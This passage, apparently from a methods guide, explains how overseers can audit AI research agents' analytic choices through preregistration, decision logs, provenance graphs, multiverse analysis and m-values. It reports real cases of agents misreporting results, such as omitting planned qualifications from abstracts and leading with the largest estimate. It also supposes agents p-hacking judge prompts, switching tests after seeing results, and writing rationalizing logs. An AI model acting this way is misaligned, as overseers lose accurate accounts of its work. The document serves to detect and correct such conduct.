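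Each amendment also carries a "blindness declaration" stating whether the person proposing the change had already seen the relevant results. If they had, Zhou and Yu require results under both the old and new rules. If the agent in the two-model example had planned the unpaired test, it could still switch to the paired one afterward, but it would have to declare that it had seen the first result and report both p-values. The safety team would then know what the original report left out.

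In one of their own projects, a study of government funding guidelines, Zhou and Yu ran a sealed test on years of data that the team had never read. The test failed, and the team withdrew the claim and halted the work, as its frozen rule required. This is a single case with no control group, and the same people designed the procedure, ran the project and measured the results. The full procedure is also laborious. Someone once ran two scripts to see their help text, and the scripts overwrote a key and made a sealed file permanently unreadable.

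Committing to a plan in advance does not ensure that an agent follows it. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), agents chose their own questions and committed to their plans before running experiments. One agent tested whether AI-generated summaries of satellite images help match similar wetlands. In its planned control tests, scrambled summaries changed the results as much as real ones did. The agent had written a rule for qualifying its claim in such a case, but its draft abstract reported the improvement without the qualification. In another run, the abstract led with the largest of four estimates and omitted planned conditions that had given different results. A second AI system with access to the records caught both problems, and the agents corrected their papers.

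Fujimura also departed from his preregistered plan of five runs, not counting a pilot. After seeing three results, he counted the pilot as one of the five and skipped the last run. He reports this as a deviation, so readers can decide how much it matters.

### How often researchers depart from plans without disclosing it

*Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 preregistered psychology studies with their plans. All 27 had received a preregistration badge from the journal that published them. Two followed their plans completely, and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 each had at least one departure that was not fully disclosed.

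| Part of the plan | No departure | All departures disclosed | Some departure undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Exclusions | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Statistical analysis | 9 | 5 | 13 |

Some of these departures were trivial, and when a plan was too vague to compare with the article, the coders assumed the study had followed it. A study with a vague plan could therefore appear more faithful to its plan than a study with a precise one. Claesen and colleagues had already excluded seven other plans that lacked basic details, six of which did not describe a statistical analysis.

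Other fields have similar problems. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 89 articles, nearly all about clinical research. It estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50% to 75% in a secondary one. Many of the articles did not report whether researchers had disclosed the discrepancies, so these figures are upper limits on how many studies had undisclosed ones. *Transparency in Cognitive Training Meta-analyses* found that authors mentioned only 17% of departures concerning outcomes in 35 preregistered meta-analyses. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four manuscripts, 28% of the sample, either matched the preregistered plan or disclosed every departure from it.

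An agent can write a good disclosure of a departure from its plan in two sentences, following the example of one of the studies that Claesen and colleagues examined. The researchers excluded eight participants under a preregistered rule, then four more who had clearly not followed the instructions. They reported that the second exclusion was not in the plan, explained why they made it, and said that including the four changed none of the results.

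There is much less evidence on agents. Two of Fujimura's five drafts ignored or omitted something the agent had planned. Poor records make it hard to learn more, because nobody can count departures from a plan that is missing or incomplete. Most of the submissions that Lee and colleagues received had this problem.

### Searching before the plan exists

A seal also doesn't cover choices the agent tried out before it wrote the plan. This is a particular problem when a language model does the measuring, as the judge does in the two-model example. An agent could try 20 versions of the judge's instructions, keep the one that makes model A look worst, and then preregister it.

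Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose measuring with a model that doesn't exist yet. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, then preregister the prompts, settings, analysis and a rule for which future models are eligible. They run the study on the first eligible model released afterward. The rule must be precise enough for an outsider to apply, or the researchers could reject models until they got a result they liked.

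Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions where they knew there was no effect. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, which should be about half the time. They tried 11 configurations (combinations of prompts and settings) on models from four companies, and counted a configuration as a successful hack if it overstated the true rate by at least three percentage points. Of the 23 hacks in the review task, 17 failed on the next model, as did 32 of the 44 in the diet task. The researchers also preregistered their own experiment, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on the first eligible release.

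In the diet task, 140 of the 184 usable results (76%) fell below the threshold for a hack. A configuration that had just worked failed on the next model almost as often (73%). This supports the protocol, because searching gained the researcher almost nothing, but it also suggests that many of the hacks were luck. Each configuration was tested on only 100 pairs of days, and a model guessing at random would reach the threshold about 31% of the time, so fresh data might have exposed many of these hacks without a new model.

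Researchers who picked their configuration strategically did slightly better, but at least 60% of their hacks still failed. The average wait for an eligible model was 14.5 days, which is very long for an agent that finishes its analysis in an hour but may be acceptable before a decision to release a model. In the two-model example, people would also have to hand-label answers again to estimate the new judge's error rates. The protocol doesn't help with exclusions or tests on data the agent already has.

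### What a decision log should contain

No plan will anticipate every choice. The agent records the rest in a decision log, writing each entry when it makes the choice. The following entry is for the choice of test, written when the agent has run the unpaired test and noticed that the prompts match.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fork | Which test to use for the difference in flag rates |
| Options | Unpaired test of two proportions; paired test on the discordant prompts |
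| Option taken | Paired test |
| Reason | Both models answered the same prompts, so the unpaired test wastes information |
| Results seen | Yes: the unpaired test gave p = 0.02, which misses the 0.01 threshold. The paired test has not run yet |
| Expected effect | A lower p-value, possibly below 0.01; no change in either rate |
| Link to code | Lines 41–58 of the comparison script, with the version number; output of the unpaired test |

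The reason is good and would have been just as good before the agent ran anything. The "Results seen" field shows the overseer what the report in the original example concealed. The expected effect is a prediction, so the agent should write it before running the new test.

Existing instructions often require less. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, told their agent to record its technical choices and the reasons for them, the tasks it had finished, and the files it had changed. They also told it to focus only on actions taken. An agent could follow these instructions fully without mentioning the options it considered but didn't run, or whether it had seen a result before making a choice. *Atlas* (2026) recommends showing the choices as branches, separating the directions an agent rejected from those it deferred, and linking each choice to the files that resulted.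 The overseer may still want the agent to try a deferred option.

The log should cover decision points rather than every step. *Beyond FAIR Data* (2026), a paper on automated laboratory instruments, points out that a fixed script can take thousands of measurements without a new high-level decision, while a single decision can redirect a whole project.

### Who keeps the log

The agent can write the log, or the environment can capture the run automatically. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, combine the two for an agent that diagnoses failures in cloud software. At each step, the agent records what it intended, what it observed and what it inferred. When it revises its plan, it names the step that prompted the change. Three separate programs also record its tool calls, commands and file changes, and save these records in a folder that the agent can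 read but not alter.

After the run, another program compares the two kinds of record and computes a fidelity score between 0 and 1. The comparison can catch an agent that reports searching the Montreal region when its request went to Ashburn. Vispute and Kadam have not yet published figures on how often the records disagree.

| | Log written by the agent | Log captured by the environment |
|---|---|---|
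| Reasons | As the agent gives them | Missing |
| Options considered but never run | Present if the agent mentions them | Missing |
| Analyses run and then dropped | Present if the agent mentions them | Present |
| Order and timing | Sometimes wrong | Reliable |
| Choices the agent never noticed | Missing | Present in the code, but not marked as choices |

Agents make honest mistakes in their logs. In three of Fujimura's runs, the agent mistook an old message for a new one after the system had shortened its conversation history, and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura took all his timings from separate records.

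Automatic capture has the opposite weakness, because it records an agent's commands but not the reasons for them. Suppose two agents each run the unpaired test and then the paired one. One had meant to check for matching prompts all along, while the other was looking for a lower p-value. The environment would record the same commands for both. It also wouldn't flag that a statistics library had dropped rows with missing values by default, and an agent that hadn't noticed wouldn't report it either, so someone has to examine the code to find such choices.

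### Linking each claim to its evidence

A complete log can still leave an overseer searching through a hundred entries for the three that matter to the headline. Claim-level provenance links each claim in a report to whatever supports it. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose a graph for agents that write literature reports. Its nodes are sources, reasoning steps and claims, and its links have types such as "supports" and "contradicts". They define four measures:

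- **Provenance coverage** is the share of claims with a complete path back to sources.
- **Provenance soundness** is the share of citations where the source really does support the claim.
- **Contradiction transparency** is the share of conflicts between sources that the report mentions.
- **Audit effort** is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

Coverage is the easiest to achieve and can be very misleading by itself. Zhou and Yu attached evidence to all 167 registered claims in their project, which is 100% coverage, but when they audited a sample of 30, only 10 had sufficient evidence.

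A number that an agent computed needs a record of how it was produced as well as a citation. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) requires every reported number to be traceable to the code version, a hash of the data, the random seed, the settings and the logs. Its main test so far covers only citations. In that test, two commercial models fabricated up to 25% of their references when pressed to cite widely, but none under Paper Pilot's rules.

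Even perfect tracing of this kind can miss a judgment call. The claim "Model A misbehaved twice as often as Model B" would trace back to the right data and code, even though the doubling depends on correcting for the judge's errors. An agent should therefore also link each claim to the relevant entries in its decision log, so that the overseer can go straight from the claim to the choices of correction and test.

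### Whether plans are too rigid for exploratory work

Much of a research agent's value lies in following up unexpected findings, and a fixed plan still allows this because the agent can depart from it. Claesen and colleagues list several good reasons to depart from a plan, including failed assumptions, mistakes in the plan and new insights, and ask only that researchers disclose the departures. In Fujimura's five final papers, the agents marked 54 of their 83 registered claims as exploratory, so their plans clearly left plenty of room for exploration.

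An agent can also explore freely on half the data, then write a plan and test it on the other half, which the environment has kept hidden. Halving the sample makes standard errors about 1.4 times as large, which may be too great a loss of precision for a small dataset.

The objection is strongest for completely open-ended work, where the agent can't name an estimand in advance. It can still set its budget beforehand and promise to report every analysis it runs. Overseers then have to rely mainly on the log. The agent should present its p-values as descriptions of what it found rather than as tests of a prediction.

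### Whether a log can be a rationalization

An agent's stated reason may have little to do with what produced the choice. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge this, and add that an agent may learn to fill the fields with plausible but empty text. They reply that doctors' case notes and judges' written opinions are also self-reports, yet people find them useful for review. That is fair, but doctors, unlike agents, can lose their licenses.

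The log is useful even if the agent's stated reason is insincere. An overseer can check the other fields against the environment's record to see whether the agent had seen a result, which options it ran, and whether the linked code does what the entry describes. The reason itself only has to be one a competent person would accept. If it is, the remaining concern is that the agent looks for good reasons only when a result is unfavorable, as Miao and colleagues' pro-immigration agent seemed to do when it questioned a negative estimate.

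A whole log might reveal a habit of making changes that favor the hypothesis, which no single entry can show. Suppose an agent changed its method 12 times after seeing results, and 11 of the changes moved the estimate toward the hypothesis. If each change were equally likely to move it either way, a split at least that favorable would happen about 0.3% of the time. The overseer would have good reason to ask for the results without those changes, even if all 12 explanations were convincing. The split wouldn't prove bias, because the changes may not be independent and fixing a real flaw can move several estimates in the same direction.

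## Measuring what the other defensible choices would have given

An overseer who sees that 11 of an agent's 12 late changes favored the hypothesis will want to know what the result would be without them. A decision log can show this only if the agent ran the analysis with and without the changes. Coding dozens of alternatives by hand is slow for a person, but an agent with a working script can often switch an option by changing one line, so it can report how much its choices affected the result as well as what they were.

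### Running every combination

The standard method is multiverse analysis, which *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) proposed for psychology. Researchers build a dataset from each combination of reasonable ways to exclude, transform and code the raw data, then run the same test on every dataset and report all the results.

Steegen and colleagues tried this on the 2013 menstrual cycle paper that found opposite effects in single and married women. They took the alternative choices from other publications by the researchers behind that study, which made the choices hard to dismiss as unreasonable. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman report in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that these multiverses contained 120 to 210 analyses. Gelman, who also worked on the Steegen paper, took the lesson to be that not much could be concluded from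 the data. Later multiverses also vary the statistical model, and a few contain billions of analyses.

An agent should fix the estimand before it varies anything. Otherwise, some of the spread in results may come from different questions rather than from uncertainty about one answer. *Visualizing vastness*, a paper on how to plot multiverse analyses, also has this as its first step.

### A grid with three forks

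Suppose the safety team repeats its comparison of models A and B on new prompts. The estimand is the difference between their true misbehavior rates, and the gap has to exceed 10 percentage points to pass the verdict rule. The agent finds three forks:

- It can correct for the judge's mistakes with one set of error rates shared by both models, or with separate rates for A and B, each based on fewer hand-labeled answers.
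- If the judge's output is unreadable, it can drop the prompt or ask the judge again.
- If several prompts are nearly identical, it can keep them all or keep one.

Two options at each of three forks make 2³ = 8 analyses. The table gives the gap from each in percentage points.

| Unreadable outputs | Near-identical prompts | Shared error rates | Separate error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | Keep all | 14 | 6 |
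| Drop | Keep one | 13 | 5 |
| Ask again | Keep all | 12 | 4 |
| Ask again | Keep one | 9 | 3 |

To see how much a fork matters, the agent compares analyses that differ only at that fork. Each fork has four such pairs. For the error rates, the differences are 8, 8, 8 and 6 points, which average 7.5.

| Fork | Average change in the gap | Pairs in which the verdict changes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared or separate error rates | 7.5 points | 3 of 4 |
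| Drop or ask again | 2.5 points | 1 of 4 |
| Keep all or keep one | 1.5 points | 1 of 4 |

If the agent's main analysis gave a gap of 14 points, it should add that using separate error rates reduces the gap to 6, which fails the rule. Neither of the other choices makes the result fail by itself, but together they reduce the gap to 9, which also fails. An agent that changed one choice at a time would have missed this combined effect.

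The team can also use the grid to decide what to do next. People can label more of the models' answers to find out whether the judge makes the same mistakes on both models. If the error rates differ, the team can ignore the column that assumes shared rates, and none of the remaining analyses pass.

### Testing a whole specification curve

A small table can hold eight results but not hundreds. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015; revised in 2020 as *Specification curve analysis*) offers a way to display and test a large set. A specification is one complete combination of choices. The researcher lists all the reasonable specifications, sorts their estimates from lowest to highest and plots them as a curve. Marks under each estimate show which options produced it, so a reader can see whether, say, all the low estimates share an exclusion rule.

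Reasonable specifications are consistent with the theory, expected to be statistically valid, and not redundant. For example, an analyst who has included log(*x* + 1) should leave out log(*x* + 1.1), because including both would count nearly the same analysis twice.

Simonsohn and colleagues applied specification curve analysis to a study which claimed that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They identified five main decisions, including which extreme storms to drop and whether to rate the femininity of names on a scale or classify them as male or female. Combining the options for each decision gave 1,728 specifications. The estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more, and 1,704 of them were in the predicted direction, but only 37 were statistically significant. Four published critiques had attacked the original analysis. Two objected that it included storms with more than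 100 deaths, one that it left out an interaction between storm intensity and dollar damages, and one that it included dollar damages at all. The curve showed that changing almost any arbitrary choice in the original analysis made the effect nonsignificant, so there was no need to decide who was right.

Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 agree, but they all come from the same storms and would tend to agree even if names had no effect. To find out what chance alone would produce, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the hurricanes, which removed any real link with deaths, and reran all 1,728 specifications. They did this 500 times. The real data had 37 significant specifications, and 425 of the shuffled datasets had at least that many. The p-value for the whole curve is therefore 425/500 = 0.85, which means the real data contained no more significant results than chance would produce.

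They also tested two claims from an experiment in which researchers sent employers fictitious résumés under distinctively Black names and other names. Each claim had 90 specifications.

| Claim | Estimates in the predicted direction | Significant estimates | p-value for the number of significant estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine hurricanes kill more people | 1,704 of 1,728 | 37 | 0.85 |
| Black applicants get fewer callbacks | 90 of 90 | 85 | < 0.002 |
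| Black applicants gain less from a better résumé | 79 of 90 | 13 | 0.16 |

An agent could easily misread the last row. Thirteen of 90 isn't strong evidence, even though it is 14%, almost three times the 5% expected by chance. When specifications overlap, false positives occur in clusters, so 13 at once is not unusual. Agreement in direction is even weaker evidence, because all 90 estimates had the same sign in about a quarter of the shuffled datasets for the callback claim.

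Shuffling works when chance decided who got which name. In observational data it would also break the links between the variable of interest and the covariates. The 2020 version therefore removes the effect by subtraction. If specification *k* estimates an effect of *b*ₖ for a variable *x* on an outcome *y*, the analyst creates a new outcome,

*y*ₖ* = *y* − *b*ₖ*x*

for which specification *k* finds exactly no effect. The analyst then draws rows at random with replacement, uses the same rows to refit every specification, and repeats this hundreds of times to get curves for a world without the effect. specr's *Inference with specification curve analysis*, a guide to a package for the statistics language R, explains that its version of this procedure handles only linear models. It also warns that an earlier development version produced p-values that were too small, which is a good reason for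 an agent to record the versions of its software.

The joint test tolerates some faulty specifications. In a simulation in the 2020 supplement, Simonsohn and colleagues fitted five regressions whose assumptions the data violated. Each regression gave a false positive more than 40% of the time, while the false positive rate for the joint test of the whole curve stayed at or just above 5%.

However, the test only assesses whether the results as a whole are compatible with no effect in any specification. In the grid for models A and B, it might rule that out without showing whether the gap is 14 points or 3. An agent that reports only the joint p-value would hide the methodological choice that matters most.

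### The m-value and Agentic Bootstrap

Miao and colleagues designed the m-value to measure how unusual a reported result is among the results that other sound analyses of the same data would give. Let *t*₀ be the reported result, such as an estimate or a *z*-statistic, and let *T*(*A*) be the result of an analysis path *A*, drawn at random from a stated distribution of paths without major errors. Then

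m = 2 × min{ Pr[*T*(*A*) ≤ *t*₀], Pr[*T*(*A*) ≥ *t*₀] }

The formula takes the smaller of the two tails and doubles it, as a two-sided p-value does.

| | p-value | m-value |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The analysis | The data |
| What varies | The data | The analysis |
| What a small value means | The result would be rare if there were no effect | The result is rare among the analyses sampled |
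| What it depends on | A null hypothesis | A distribution of analysis paths |

To estimate it, someone needs a large sample of paths, which agents can log as they work. Miao and colleagues call their method Agentic Bootstrap, after the bootstrap, a statistical technique that resamples data. On the immigration question it worked as follows:

1. A language model wrote personas with opposing beliefs, plus a neutral one.
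2. As in the persona experiment, 20 agents per persona each fitted 100 models. They logged the estimate, standard error, p-value and sample size of every model, along with its choices on seven dimensions, such as the outcome, the sample and the covariates.
3. An AI reviewer checked every model and removed those with a major error, which left 4,392 of about 6,000.
4. The estimate of m for any reported result is twice the share of the remaining models in the smaller tail.

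Each model cost about $0.016 and each run about $1.68, so the 60 runs cost about $100. The same sample can be reused for every claim on that question.

The results varied widely. About 71% of the models gave a negative estimate, and the middle 95% of *z*-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9. When expressed as effect sizes, this range was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis. An overseer who saw only one analysis and its confidence interval would have missed most of the uncertainty.

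Suppose 20 agents each contribute 50 sound models, 1,000 in all, and another agent reports *z* = 2.4 (p = 0.016). If 20 of the 1,000 models have a *z* of 2.4 or more, the smaller tail is 0.02, and doubling that gives m = 0.04. The reported result would be unlikely if there were no effect, and it is also higher than 98% of the other models' results.

The estimate of m has a standard error of its own. With a tail share of *q* from *K* independent models, it is

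2 × √(*q*(1 − *q*) / *K*)

or about 0.009 here. But models from the same run resemble one another. If the correlation within a run is 0.1, the variance is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as large and the standard error rises to about 0.02, so the true m could easily be 0.08. Miao and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole runs when they compute uncertainty. For an overseer it means that 20 more runs are worth much more than 1,000 more models from the same runs.

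### What the m-values of human analyses show

Miao and colleagues computed m-values for 897 specifications by the 42 human teams. If the human specifications were typical of the agents' analyses, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01. The actual figures were 13.5% and 1.8%. Among statistically significant specifications, 40% of the human teams' had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'.

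They see this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of model that the agents never produced, and some may look extreme for that reason. The 897 specifications are also far from independent, since each team contributed about 21, so a few unusual teams could account for much of the excess.

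A large m-value can also be misleading. Miao and colleagues call a result with a small p-value and a large m-value a "robust signal". On the immigration question, *z* = −4 and *z* = 2.5 contradict each other, but both are significant and within the middle 95%, so both would count as robust signals. An agent that reports an m-value should therefore always give the range as well.

### Whether frequencies across analyses mean anything

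In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Jessica Hullman (2026) describes asking Claude Code, with deliberately little guidance, to reproduce one of her papers and add a multiverse analysis. This was far faster than doing the work by hand, but Claude Code summarized the results by how often they were significant across models with different covariate structures. Hullman objects that specifications are not draws from a probability distribution. Only one process generated the data, and counting how many models agree doesn't show which of them describes it.

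She is right about this use of frequencies. Three of the eight analyses in the grid pass the verdict rule, but that doesn't make it 37.5% likely that A is worse. If the agent added a third way to correct for the judge's errors, and all four new analyses failed, the share would drop to 3 of 12, or 25%, although nobody had learned anything about the models. Rohrer and colleagues discuss a safer reading, in which every result from a justified analysis is possible, regardless of how many analyses produce it. On that reading, the gap is between 3 and 14 points before allowing for sampling error. They admit that readers and authors find this unattractive.

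The objection doesn't undermine the joint test of a specification curve, because the test uses the number of significant results only to compare real data with shuffled data. It partly undermines the m-value. The m-value's distribution describes what analysts do, and the agents' models really are draws from a stated procedure, so the m-value can show that a result is unusual. But an unusual result isn't necessarily wrong. If most agents fail to group respondents by country, an agent that does group them may get a very small m-value. A very small m-value is therefore a reason for the overseer to ask what the analysis did differently.

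The report also has to describe the procedure, because the mix of personas affects m. Suppose 10% of the models from one persona, 2% from the neutral persona and none from the opposing persona reach the reported value. With equal numbers from each, the tail is 4% and m is 0.08, but with only neutral agents, m is 0.04.

### Indefensible options in the grid

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warn that a multiverse misleads if its options aren't truly arbitrary, because poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect. Each two-option fork with one bad option halves the share of sound analyses, so three such forks leave only one in eight. Del Giudice and Gangestad would treat options as interchangeable only with good reason to think they measure the same thing equally well, target the same effect and have similar precision. If that is uncertain,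 they recommend treating the multiverse as exploratory.

Rohrer and colleagues describe a case from political science in which a set of multiverses seemed to show that results were highly unstable. Katrin Auspurg reexamined the multiverses with a clear estimand and found that many of the models were no longer justified and had produced much of the instability.

One response is to screen the options. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) has independent raters help decide which paths to include. Miao and colleagues used AI reviewers, which removed about a quarter of the agents' models. But these reviewers were told to accept a different measure or sample as a reasonable choice, so they screened for errors rather than differences in estimand. The 4,392 models cover attitudes to policies on jobs, health care, housing and other areas, and immigration may well affect these attitudes differently.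 Some of the spread that the m-value treats as analytic uncertainty may therefore come from differences in the research question.

An agent can reduce the problem by giving a reason for each option and showing the results with and without any option a reviewer disputes, but it can't remove the disagreement. Hullman (2026) points out in *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, a blog post about the paper with Rohrer and Gelman, that people who can't agree on one analysis are unlikely to agree on a whole set of them.

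### Agents that share a model or a prompt

Twenty runs of one model cannot be treated as the work of twenty independent analysts. If the model always handles missing values in the same way, adding runs will not produce any variation at that fork in the multiverse. A sound but unfamiliar analysis will then look extreme, and a mistake common to all the runs will look normal. The prompt can also narrow the range of analyses. Balaji and colleagues note that Miao and colleagues' agents worked within seven preset dimensions, which can miss choices just as a fixed catalogue does.

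Miao and colleagues checked this in part by rebuilding the sample with a different agent, Codex running GPT-5.4. The two sets of m-values had a rank correlation of 0.93 and fell on the same side of 0.05 for 93% of the human specifications. But if each version flags 13.5% of specifications, a 7% disagreement rate means that about a quarter of those flagged by one version are not flagged by the other. Both versions also used the same method, so the check can't reveal a gap in the instructions.

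An overseer can widen the set of alternative analyses by using models from several companies, leaving some prompts open-ended, and adding any approaches that human teams have taken with similar data. This should help, but nobody has shown how many different models it takes to cover the choices competent people would make.

### Shopping for a multiverse

Choosing which analyses to include is also a judgment call, and it can decide the outcome. Rohrer and colleagues describe two groups that ran specification curves on the same three datasets about teenagers and digital technology. Orben and Przybylski concluded that any association with well-being was small. Twenge and colleagues disputed some of their decisions, focused on girls and social media, and found a substantial negative association. Both groups could defend their choices without hiding anything. But an agent could build 20 such curves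 in an afternoon and report only the one whose result it preferred. In the grid for models A and B, it could leave out separate error rates and report that three of four reasonable analyses agree.

Simonsohn and colleagues reply that it is harder to select a whole family of analyses undetected than a single analysis. That defense was stronger when building a family took weeks. Their other suggestion, preregistering the curve, works well for agents, because the overseer can check the environment's record of the run for analyses that the agent computed but left out. The overseer can also ask a second agent to propose options from the data description alone, since an agent that hasn't seen the results can't choose options to suit them.

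### When a few targeted checks are better

A full multiverse makes sense when reruns take little compute and the agent has made many small choices that might interact. It makes much less sense when each analysis requires training a model. Suppose an experiment has eight forks with two options each, every training run takes 100 GPU hours, and each configuration needs three random seeds. The full grid has 256 configurations and would take 76,800 GPU hours. Changing one choice at a time needs only nine configurations and 2,700 GPU hours, just within the 3,000 hours each agent had in InnovationEval.

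The agent can often run more analyses with less compute by separating the choices that require retraining from those that don't. If it saves its checkpoints and the model's answers, it can vary the metric, the exclusions and the statistical test with almost no extra compute. Suppose five of the eight choices are of this kind. The agent then trains the main configuration and one alternative for each of the other three choices, which takes 12 runs and 1,200 hours, and scores each configuration under all 32 combinations of the five. This gives 128 analyses with less than half the compute needed to change all eight choices one at a time.

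Chance variation between training runs limits what a few checks can show. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. An agent that changes the learning rate, sees the score fall by one point and reports that the result is sensitive to the learning rate may be describing noise. The same is true of an agent that sees no change and reports that the result is robust.

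With seven training forks and a budget of eight runs, the agent can estimate each fork's effect more precisely with a fractional factorial design than by changing one choice at a time. It arranges the runs so that each option appears in four of them, then compares the average of those four with the average of the other four. This lowers the standard deviation of each comparison from 1.4 points to 0.7, with no extra runs. However, the design assumes the forks don't interact, and if they do, the agent may mistake an interaction between two choices for the effect of a third. The agent could also run a random sample of the full grid, which both Simonsohn and colleagues and *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, accept when the whole set is too large.

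Targeted checks are also better when the doubt concerns one particular choice. Auspurg argues that a few carefully chosen models are a better test of robustness than billions of regressions. If the safety team is worried that the judge is unfair to model A, hand-labeling another hundred of A's answers will help more than a thousand reanalyses that all rely on the same judge. The agent should still commit to its list of checks before it sees the main result, and report every one it ran.

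## Deciding which choices to raise, when, and in what form

An agent that logs its choices and tests the alternatives will produce far more than an overseer can read. The microscopy agent that Di Bernardo and colleagues built, for example, had 212 settings in a single run. If a report gives every choice equal prominence, the overseer can easily miss the one that matters. The agent has to sort its choices, and the overseer should know the rule in advance.

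### A rule for sorting choices

An agent can ask about a choice before acting, note it in the decision log and continue, or report it at the end, in the part of the final report that the overseer reads first. Every choice the agent notices belongs in the log. The agent can use five tests to decide which ones also need a question or a place in the report.

| Test | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
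| Does the choice rest on knowledge or values that only the overseer has? | Ask, if a wrong guess would be costly. Otherwise give the result under each answer |
| Would the work be costly to redo? | Settle the choice before starting, by asking or by a cheap trial |
| Could a defensible alternative flip the conclusion or change its stated certainty? | Report it at the end, beside the claim it affects |
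| Did the agent choose after seeing results that the choice affects? | Report it, with the result from before the change |
| Does the choice depart from the plan? | Log it at once and report the results both ways. Ask first if it changes the estimand |

If all five answers are no, recording the choice in the log is enough. The agent's sensitivity results show whether an alternative flips the conclusion. If the agent lacked the resources to test an important alternative, it should report the choice as untested. A question the overseer has answered may still belong in the report, because the people who rely on the result are often not the ones who answered it.

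This is how the rule might sort some of the choices in the two-model example.

| Choice | Reason | When to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a true but misleading answer counts as misbehavior | Only the safety team can say, and changing it means relabeling answers | Ask before starting |
| Whether the five behaviors are one investigation | Only the team can say, but applying both thresholds takes seconds | Report the verdict under both if they differ |
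| Whether the judge errs equally often on both models | Unequal errors could remove most of the gap | Report at the end |
| Switching to the paired test | The agent had already seen a p-value | Log at once, report both p-values |
| Asking the judge again after an unreadable output | Makes no difference to the verdict here | Log only |

Asking the team about a choice gets harder once results are in. If the agent asks which test to use and mentions that one gives p = 0.02 and the other p = 0.002, the team faces the same temptation as the agent to pick the test with the smaller p-value. The agent should describe the options and leave out the results.

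### When a question is worth the interruption

A question saves work only if the overseer would have disagreed with the agent's choice. The agent should therefore ask when

*p* × *R* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of disagreement, *R* is the cost of redoing the work, and *C* is the cost of the interruption, including any time the agent spends waiting. In the invented figures below, an interruption costs 10 minutes of the team's time.

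| Choice | *p* | *R* | *p* × *R* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as misbehavior | 30% | 180 minutes | 54 minutes | Ask |
| One investigation or five | 40% | 1 minute | 0.4 minutes | Continue |
| Whether to drop prompts that aren't in English | 5% | 60 minutes | 3 minutes | Continue |

The agent is least sure about the choice in the second row, but it shouldn't ask about it because a wrong guess takes almost no effort to fix. For the definition of misbehavior, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of disagreement is above 10/180, or about 6%.

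This formula assumes that the team will notice a choice it disagrees with. If it notices with probability *d*, and relying on the wrong result would cost *H*, the expected cost of not asking is

*p* × [*d* × *R* + (1 − *d*) × *H*]

An agent that discloses its choices clearly in the final report needs to ask fewer questions during the work. Suppose the wrong result would waste 20 hours. If the report doesn't mention the dropped prompts and the team has a 20% chance of noticing, the expected loss is 0.05 × (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 1,200), or about 49 minutes, so the agent should have asked. If the report states the exclusion clearly and the chance of noticing rises to 95%, the expected loss falls to about 6 minutes and the agent can carry on without asking.

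The hardest quantity to estimate is *p*, the chance of a correction. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a simple approximation, in which the agent lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a weight, and subtracts the largest weight from 1. If the weights are 70%, 20% and 10%, *p* is 30%. The estimate is too low when the user wants something that isn't on the list.

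In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort it demands of the user. In four settings, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives. But when Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) adapted the method for customer-service agents in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, it didn't reduce the burden on users. Under a fixed cap on questions, the agents also chose less valuable questions with the method than without it. Weighing gain against effort is sound, but an agent may estimate them poorly.

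### Capping the number of questions

A cap on questions is cruder and easier to enforce. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in four customer-service settings with simulated users. They counted each question as one to three units of attention, with more for questions that were hard to read or not worth asking. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the total by only 16%, while a cap of three questions reduced it by 36% and kept 94% of the task score. But agents that asked nothing already got much of that score. Of the improvement that came from asking questions, a cap of three kept 80% and a cap of one kept only 49%.

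Their definition of a question worth asking is useful for research agents too. The answer must be missing from the conversation, impossible to look up, necessary for the task, and something the user can supply. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they found one conversation more tiring, it was the one whose questions were less worthwhile about 74% of the time, and the one whose questions had more words only 57% of the time, which is close to chance. An overseer will probably mind a long question about the estimand less than a short one that the agent could answer from the data dictionary.

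Caps on questions worked less well for research. In a separate test where agents had to search for an answer and the user held up to 20 clues, caps of one to eight questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by 16% and lowered the score by about three points out of 100. For a long study, it may be better to collect the questions and put them to the overseer with the plan, when the overseer is already reading closely. The microscopy agent did roughly this.

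### Why early questions are worth more

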